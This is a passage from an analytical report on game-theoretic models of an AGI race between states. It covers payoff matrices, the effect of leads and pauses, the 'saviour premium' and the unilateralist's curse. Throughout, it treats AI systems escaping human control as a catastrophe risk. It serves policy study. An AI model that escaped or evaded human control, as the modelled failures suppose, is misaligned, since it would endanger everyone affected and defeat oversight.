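The 18% is probably too high for the complete halt that Roussel and colleagues have in mind, since a state that has stopped work seems unlikely to win nearly one race in five. The figure better suits a state that keeps building but takes more care. That state's own system would carry some risk, which would raise the ratio again.

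### If restraint gives the rival more time

Holding back could help even if the rival is certain to win, because a rival with no competitor can develop AGI more slowly. In Tan's model, control becomes more likely the longer safety research continues, but his comparison of the leader with the follower assumes that AGI arrives at the same time in either case, so it leaves out this possible benefit.

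Suppose the chance of control is 50% after five years of research and 75% after ten, which fits his formula. The prize is 50 and the other numbers are as before. If both states race, one of them deploys after five years, and each can expect −38. If one state drops out, the other would expect −26 from deploying after five years, so it has no reason to deploy that early. If it waits until the tenth year, it can expect 11.5, and the state that dropped out can expect −25. Dropping out is therefore better than racing by 13, even though the rival takes the whole prize.

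Tan accepts something close to this. If the leader can verify that its rival is far from deploying, he expects it to "step off the ledge" and take its time over safety. But the rival will relax only if a state drops out credibly and stays out. He warns that a lagging state may rush out an unsafe system when it sees it is about to lose.

### Does racing make the rival race?

So far we have assumed that the rival will race whatever the state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain of this, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. No country is bound to race, and they argue that a country is substantially less likely to race if its rival refrains.

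They give two reasons. First, a state that races may convince its rival that mutual restraint is hopeless and that only racing can prevent its own domination. Second, a state that isn't racing has other ways to change its rival's mind, such as offering cooperation or threatening sabotage. The belief that a race is inevitable could therefore be self-fulfilling.

Under the RAND payoffs, a country has more reason to hold back if racing would provoke its rival. With c = 3, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. If a country's choice has no influence on its rival, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of racing. If racing would certainly provoke the rival to race as well, racing yields 3, and holding back is better as long as the rival is less than 60% likely to race unprovoked. With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but a country that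 would certainly provoke its rival by racing should still hold back if the chance of an unprovoked race is below one in three.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no true AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public rhetoric or visible investments for the view that it was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues still held in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it.

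There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a moratorium by pointing to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national race, though it could become the basis for one.

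If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American talk of winning had not provoked a Chinese race more than a year after the White House put it on the cover of its AI plan. That could mean provocation is weaker than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, or only that governments respond to what their rivals build rather than what they announce. In either case, a state that holds back can reassure its rival only if the rival can see that it is holding back and has time to respond.

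The argument also assumes that the rival would race mainly out of fear. For a rival in an assurance game, evidence of restraint removes the reason to race. But if the rival's T is higher than its R, the other side's restraint gives it the chance to race alone, which is what it wants. A state's own racing might deter such a rival if a race between the two would be much more dangerous than a race by one.

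### When a second racer adds to the danger

The basic RAND model cannot show whether a second racer makes things worse, because it uses the same cost c whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues suggest letting the cost rise when both race, but they do not work out what would follow. This report extends their model below, using costs invented for illustration.

Let c1 be the expected cost to each country if one races, and c2 the expected cost if both do. Keeping A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the payoffs become:

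| Situation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| R: both hold back | 6 |
| T: races alone | 8 − c1 |
| P: both race | 6 − c2 |
| S: holds back alone | 4 − c1 |

The speed gain, g, is still 2, and it is the same whether the rival races or not. The two comparisons are now:

T − R = g − c1

P − S = g − (c2 − c1)

A country whose rival is holding back should compare the speed gain with all the danger that a single racer creates. If its rival is racing, it should compare the same gain with only the danger that it would add by joining in. The four possible combinations produce four games:

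| c1 | c2 | Added by the second racer (c2 − c1) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

If the second racer adds nothing to the risk, c2 equals c1 and the two cancel, as they do for Tan. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c1 is below 2 and an assurance game if c1 is above 2. If c2 exceeds c1 by more than 2, the risk holds back a country whose rival is already racing.

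Suppose each hurried system has a probability p of escaping control, the two failures are independent, and either one would ruin everybody, a loss of D. The first racer adds an expected loss of pD. The second adds to this only if the first system stays under control, which has probability 1 − p, so it adds p(1 − p)D.

With D = 100 and p = 10%, the first racer adds 10 and the second adds 9. Both are far above the speed gain of 2, so the game is harmony, and a country should hold back even if its rival is racing. At p = 1%, the first adds 1 and the second 0.99, both below 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In between, the game is an assurance game only when p is between 2% and about 2.04%. At p = 99%, the first system is almost certain to ruin everyone, so the second adds only 0.99, and a country whose rival is racing has reason to race too.

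If the failures are independent, nearly any risk large enough to stop a country from racing alone would also stop it from joining a race. This is almost the opposite of Tan's result, and it depends on two demanding assumptions, that both systems get built and that each is a separate threat. If the first superintelligence can prevent a second, as Tan's winner-takes-all contest implies, the second racer's system may never be able to do harm.

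The failures may also have a common cause. Two laboratories that use similar methods could both succeed or both fail, depending on whether those methods work on very capable systems. In the 10% example, suppose that nine out of ten failures of the second system would coincide with a failure of the first. The second racer would then add 1 percentage point of risk instead of 9, and the countries would be back in an assurance game. A government whose rival is already racing should therefore give more weight to how much danger its own project would add than to how dangerous AGI is overall.

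### What could make two racers more than twice as dangerous?

Abraham and colleagues regard a game of chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI. With a fixed cost, it would require odd conditions, such as the slower country being more likely to finish first. If the cost can vary, chicken requires the cost with one racer (c1) to be below the speed gain and the cost added by a second racer (c2 − c1) to be above it. The second racer must therefore add more danger than the first, more than doubling the total. Independent failures can't produce this, because the second racer would add only p(1 − p)D, which is always less than the first racer's pD.

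Deeper safety cuts could make the risk large enough to hold the second state back. A country that races alone may have enough of a lead to do some testing, but two countries racing each other may both skip it. Suppose a lone racer's system has a 1% chance of escaping control, and competition raises the chance to 2% for each system. With D = 100, c1 is 1 and c2 is about 4, because the chance that at least one system escapes is 3.96%. The second racer adds almost 3, which is more than the speed gain, so the game is chicken. If only the first system finished mattered, c2 would be 2, and competition would have to raise the risk above 3% to have the same effect.

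The finding stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* makes this kind of response plausible. The size of the effect for governments is much less certain, and the model depends on the effect being large.

War is another possible cause. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two competing states could each think they were stronger and expect to win a war. A state that was losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made. Most of these dangers require two serious competitors, so they could add more to c2 than to c1.

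The danger of a preventive war may be a reason to join the race, although Katzke and Futerman count it against racing. A state that holds back has especially strong reasons to attack its rival's project, because it has no project of its own to rely on. The risk of such an attack would add to c1, and if joining the race made the state less likely to attack, c2 − c1 would be smaller.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. It is therefore unclear whether counting the risk of war makes a game of chicken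 more likely.

### Who would yield?

In the chicken example, a country that races alone gets 7 and its rival gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, and if both hold back, each gets 6. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, each races with a probability of one half, so both race a quarter of the time. Each can then expect 4.5, less than the 6 it would get if both held back. An agreement to hold back would not be stable, because each country could get 7 by breaking it while the other kept to it.

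A country could try to settle the matter by committing to race first, for example by building huge data centres and making it politically impossible to stop. An early commitment brings the rival into the race in an assurance game, but persuades it to stay out in chicken. In chicken, conspicuous restraint also invites the rival to race alone, so the advice of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could backfire. A government that mistakes one game for the other may cause the outcome it most wants to avoid.

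Differences between the countries can also decide who yields. Suppose one country is so afraid of losing that its speed gain is 4, while the other's is still 2. If joining the race adds an expected harm of 3, the first country races whatever its rival does, and the second does better by yielding. Roussel and colleagues found that the country that yields may even be the leader.

A country that thinks the risk is small will also be less willing to yield, even if it is wrong. This gives each government a reason to hide any doubts about safety, since a rival that thinks it is reckless is more likely to back down. If both governments hide their doubts and wait for the other to yield, they may end up in the race that both consider the worst outcome.

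## How do a lead and the pressure to hurry change the bet?

A state chooses how careful to be, and one with a long lead can be more careful than one that expects its rival to overtake it. Most of the calculations so far leave this out, because they use a fixed risk for racing and treat the two states as equals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. If he is right, p depends partly on the race itself.

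### How much safety a competitor gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

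The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, the extra point seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.5, a completely reckless team beats any completely safe one.

In this model, a safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers another team's safe win exactly as bad as a disaster.

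Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40%. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions at all.

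### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, in which the n teams know less. The table gives the Nash equilibrium in each case.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if µ is small | Risk of disaster if µ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] |
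| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n + 1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] |

The formulas for large µ apply once µ reaches en when teams know nothing, en − e + 1 when they know only their own capability, and e when they know everyone's. For two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
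|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams can't tell whether they are ahead. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and every precaution it drops puts that win at risk. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Per unit of safety cut, the team gains se/µ and loses 1/n, so the two balance when its safety level s is µ/(en).

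When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they would seldom win by being careful. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close contest between the strongest teams, which is more common than a race where every team is weak. As µ rises from 2 to 3 at full enmity, the risk therefore falls by more than half when knowledge is private but by less than a third when it is public.

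Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 60% if teams know nothing and 67% in the other two cases.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to not knowing their own capability, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Developers can now measure their models against their competitors' every few months, so the cases with private and public knowledge are more relevant. Which of the two is safer depends on the enmity between teams and on µ.

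### How luck changes the effect of information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result partly a matter of luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

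The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 98% of the time at m = 20. As m grows further, the model approaches the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. They also found that publicity makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut precautions drastically if they learn they are close. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

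Decisiveness may rise during a race as builders learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, physicists were still publishing important results on fission, and estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of American GDP.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to build their own, and learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and built six weapons without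 starting a race.

These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each one to illustrate a single combination of secrecy and distance between rivals. The missile example is also stronger evidence of haste than of neglected safety.

The argument for secrecy is also limited because, in both models, each state chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what its rival does. If states can respond, information also lets them reward restraint and notice when it ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play this role where agreements are possible. Their result is a warning about publicity in a race without an agreement, and it doesn't show that inspections would be dangerous under an agreement.

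### When ruin can be worse than defeat

The most alarming numbers above come from e = 1, where a state considers being beaten as bad as being destroyed. Roussel and colleagues value ruin separately from a loss. In their notation, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and ruin is worth −C, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and C corresponds to the earlier ratio of D to V.

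In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same fear of ruin would lower enmity, e. Rescaling the payoffs so that a safe win is 1 and ruin is 0 gives e = W/(1 + C). If two states think ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good (C = 9), e is only 0.1 even when the winner takes everything (W = 1). A leader that knew its rival's capability would then need a lead of 0.1 to be completely safe. Much of the recklessness in this model therefore depends on assuming that defeat is as bad as ruin.

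Each state either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85). Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. When both states make the same choice, a leader that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much as if its capability had risen by 0.15. They express this gain as B = (1 − s)/σ.

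Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of C above which a state prefers to pause. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, so that Q is 1 − P for the leader and P for the laggard. The thresholds are:

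- If the rival pauses: C = [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1
- If the rival races: C = [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1

In these two formulas s is 0.85, the safety level of a state that races. Each formula applies to both states, which makes four thresholds. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they are:

| Lead | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
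|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | below 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The value of C determines which world the states are in:

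| Lead | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

For equal states, the boundaries are the ratios of 1.6 and 8.9 found earlier. With a lead of 0.2, once C passes 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6.

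The leader is more cautious because it will probably win even if it pauses. Suppose the laggard is racing. If the leader races too, it has a 75% chance of a safe win, and the chance of ruin is 15%. If it pauses, its effective lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, its chance of a safe win falls to 62%, and the chance of ruin falls to 5.7%. Pausing therefore lowers its chance of a safe win by 12.6 percentage points and the chance of ruin by 9.3 points. How bad ruin would be affects this choice, whereas it canceled out in Tan's model, because here a state that pauses can still win.

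The same pause gives the laggard an opportunity. If it races while the leader is paused, its chance of a safe win rises from 12% to 32%, but it takes on the same 5.7% risk of ruin.

A lead therefore makes a mutual pause harder to start but easier to guarantee. It is harder to start because the laggard has little to gain from pausing, so the required C rises from 1.6 at parity to 3.6 with a lead of 0.2. At C = 2, equal states could agree to pause, but the laggard in an unequal race would refuse. At C = 5, equal states might still race out of mistrust, while a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would pause regardless and the laggard would follow.

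The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds at parity drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident of winning a race.

The model fits very careful development better than a complete halt, because one state always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both pause. The model also uses 0.15 for both the danger of racing and the advantage gained by racing, though there is no obvious reason for the two to be equal. If racing brought a larger advantage for the same danger, all four thresholds would rise.

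### Will the laggard gamble?

A laggard that can't win might give up. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models races for risky technologies, whether it does depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far apart. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is closer to the leader gambles on the technology, and the shared danger then falls if it draws level. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for public knowledge, with a tie being the most dangerous position. Widening the gap could therefore make a laggard either more or less reckless, depending on whether it still has a chance of winning.

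There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

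The experimenters had not planned to analyze race position, and the effect of being further ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. A reckless player could also ruin only itself, not its opponent. The most robust finding was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so. If governments behave similarly, a leader's visible care could calm a trailing rival even while the lead alarms that rival.

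### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger of losing control was to get far enough ahead to slow down at the critical moment. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, s = Δ/e, a longer lead likewise allows more caution. Practical plans also commonly assume that a lead will be used this way. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one plan in which the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work, and another in which a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on it. The most ambitious plan relies on strong international cooperation instead and allows ten years. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

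A model by the economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, can give a rough idea of how much such a lead would improve safety. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, the knowledge gained from a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger still to come.

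Suppose the leader stops improving its AI just before this period, continues its safety research, and then resumes at full speed. If the pause adds no danger of its own, Gan's numbers imply:

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 2 months | 69% |
| 6 months | 56% |
| 12 months | 39% |
| 24 months | 16% |

A six-month pause, which Aschenbrenner imagined taking out of a two-year lead, would make catastrophe a good deal less likely, but still more likely than not. If the initial risk were 25%, the same pause would lower it to about 16%. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the most important one, the productivity of safety research, comes from fitting the model to the same scenario. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems already in use.

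Time seems to matter more than the safety budget in this model. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A shared speed limit that stretches the period from 18 months to 69 months lowers the risk to 4.1%.

#### When a close rival uses up the time

If the leader pauses, the laggard can keep going. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies and assumes that disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research improves. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

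In one example, the leader is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. It slows to the speed of safety research while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its whole lead for a short period of safety, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A brief slowdown against a rival that keeps racing is worthwhile only if the danger is greater than in this example. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races on in any case, because waiting for it would take too long.

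The lead gives the leader limited time, and what happens when that time runs out depends on the follower. The leader may gain lasting safety if it uses the time to reach an agreement or to find safety methods it can give its rival. If it only makes its own system safer, it still has to face the rival's system later, unless its own system can stop the rival from finishing.

The leader also has to know how long its lead is. Fudenberg and Koh find that secret models make restraint harder to sustain, since a company can build an advantage before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay before a new model becomes public is short enough. A government that suspects a hidden project may not dare to use a lead it actually has. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for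 the bomb".

#### When the leader's own haste uses up the time

How a state gets its lead matters as much as how long the lead is. Suppose two states would both reach AGI in six years at a careful pace. One hurries and gets there in three, while its rival, hurrying to keep up, needs four. The winner has a year to spend on safety, but it lost three by hurrying. A state that gets its lead by slowing its rival doesn't lose that time, which is an advantage of the export controls that Anthropic favours, at least if they don't provoke the rival into hurrying.

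A state may also be unable to stop once it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials who think this way will see any shrinking of the lead as an emergency, even when it results from a deliberate safety pause.

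The American lead also belongs to several companies that are racing one another. In Gan's model, three companies race through the dangerous period in 18 months even with no foreign competitor. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds all three. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

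Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called that same month for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that his company, Anthropic, has also said a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part. A government could impose a common pace on its own companies, which would solve the coordination problem within its country. It could then slow them down by as much as the whole national lead, instead of the few weeks or months that separate one company from the next.

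Even then, a lead long enough to win may be too short to make winning safe. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half of AI's progress and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months. A rival three months behind at the finish would have only half the leader's capability on Gan's scale, which could be decisive. But three months of safety research would remove less than a quarter of the danger still to come. Faster AI progress shortens the lead needed for dominance, which leaves the leader less time to make sure that it, and not its AI, will be in control.

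## Would a state be right to trust its own safety work?

A government that trusts its own engineers can accept that AGI is dangerous and still race. It may think its project is safe enough to justify the risk. Or it may only think its project is safer than its rival's, which takes much less confidence but can also lead it to race.

### The saviour premium

In Tan's basic model, both states are equally likely to keep control, so the cost of ruin drops out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy. In a later part of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he supposes that a state believes it is the safer of the two. Let q₁ be its own chance of keeping control, as it sees things, and q₂ its rival's. V, D and I are still the prize, the cost of ruin and the investment. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

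Leader: q₁V − (1 − q₁)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q₂)D

Leader − follower = q₁V − I + D(q₁ − q₂)

Tan calls the last term, D(q₁ − q₂), the "saviour premium". It is the harm the state expects to prevent by deploying before a more dangerous rival does.

Suppose a state gives itself a 0.6 chance of keeping control and its rival 0.5, ruin is a loss of 100, and the investment is 1. The premium is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so deploying first beats letting the rival deploy by 0.6V + 9, where V is the value of the prize. The preemption threshold is (1 − 10)/0.6 = −15, which means the state would race even if winning were itself a loss, as long as that loss was smaller than 15. If the state thought its rival was as safe as itself, the threshold would be 1.7.

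| Cost of ruin (D) | Saviour premium | Deploying beats letting the rival deploy if V exceeds | Deploying beats nobody deploying if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 10 | −15 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −165 | 668 |

Greater fear of disaster speeds up the race here because the state sees its own deployment as a safety measure. Each unit added to D lowers the state's expected payoff by 0.5 if its rival deploys, but by only 0.4 if the state does. It also makes deploying worse compared with nobody deploying. With D at 100 and a worthless prize, the state expects −41 if it deploys, −50 if its rival does, and 0 if neither does. A government that cares only about preventing a catastrophe would therefore accept a 40% chance of causing one if it expected its rival to deploy otherwise.

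The premium disappears if the rival stops, so being safer than a rival is no reason to race alone.

### Why both sides cannot be the safer one

Each state can believe that it is the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. If each puts the chance of avoiding ruin at 0.6 if it wins and 0.5 if its rival wins, both have a premium of 10 and both race. If the true figure is 0.5 for each, the winner runs a 50% risk of ruin while believing the risk is 40%.

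If the two states agreed on which was safer, fear of disaster would restrain the less safe one. That state would have a negative premium. With the same numbers, it would gain 0.5V − 11 by deploying first, so it would let its rival go ahead unless the prize exceeded 22. If D were 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 202. But when each state thinks the other is the careless one, fear of disaster restrains neither.

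The premium outweighs the investment whenever q₁ − q₂ is greater than I/D, which is only one percentage point in this example and a tenth of a point if D is 1,000. No government can measure its own chance of controlling a superintelligence to within a percentage point, let alone that of a rival whose work is partly secret. National pride could easily lead a government to believe in a difference that large.

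The true difference in risk between a careful state and a careless one may also be smaller than a comparison of their safety budgets suggests. Suppose there is an even chance that known methods of control will work on a superintelligence. If they work, the careful state keeps control 95% of the time and the careless one 85%. If they don't, both lose control. Their overall chances of keeping control are then 47.5% and 42.5%, so the careful state's advantage is 5 points instead of 10. Most of the risk each state faces is the 50% chance that the methods don't work, which neither can reduce by applying them more carefully.

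Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of three American AI companies, all competing in the same race. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's description of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman's claim that American-led AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's claim is mostly about who would control a working system, so it belongs in V.

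#### When going first does not help

Even a state that really is safer may gain nothing by going first. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so the rival's system never comes into use. If the rival deploys anyway and the two systems fail independently, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, compared with 50% if the rival had deployed alone. The safer state's deployment then raises the risk by 20 percentage points instead of lowering it by 10. A state can claim to be saving the world from its rival's AGI only if it has some way of stopping that AGI, which again means relying on the decisive strategic advantage.

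A safer state can also lose its advantage by hurrying. In Tan's formula, the chance of control rises with the time spent on safety research. If the safer state would have a 0.6 chance of control after five years and its rival 0.5, deploying only about 15 months early would lower the safer state's chance to 0.5.

Tan suggests that real differences in safety research could create the premium, even if neither state holds mistaken beliefs. A state that raises its chance of control from 0.5 to 0.6 through secret safety work makes its own system less dangerous, but it also gains a new reason to deploy before its rival. If it shared the methods and they worked equally well for the rival, the risk would fall whichever state won, and the premium would be zero.

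### Why the state that goes ahead is probably too optimistic

Suppose five states could each build AGI alone. The true risk of losing control is 20%, but nobody knows this. The states' own estimates are 8%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 32%, which are right on average. If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state should race alone only if the risk is below 10%. Four of the states hold back, but the one that estimated 8% goes ahead, so the state that most underestimates the risk decides for all five.

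Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Random errors are enough to cause it, even if nobody is biased, because only the most favourable estimate leads to action.

In their model, a project has a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which happens by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead rises quickly with their number:

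| Agents able to act alone | Chance that someone goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

With only two superpowers the effect is moderate, but it grows if several companies or smaller states can also build AGI. The curse also applies to agreements, because if a pause needs everyone's consent, the state with the lowest estimate of the risk can block it.

One remedy is for each agent to be more cautious than its own estimate seems to require. An agent's decision to go ahead matters only if all the others have declined, and their refusal is evidence that its estimate is too favourable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much to adjust when a project is as likely to be good as bad and the agents' errors are about as large as the differences in value between projects. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should require an estimate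 above 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, each should require an estimate above the full size of a typical error. Alternatively, the agents could pool their evidence or vote. In the example of the five states, the median estimate is 20%, so a vote would stop the project.

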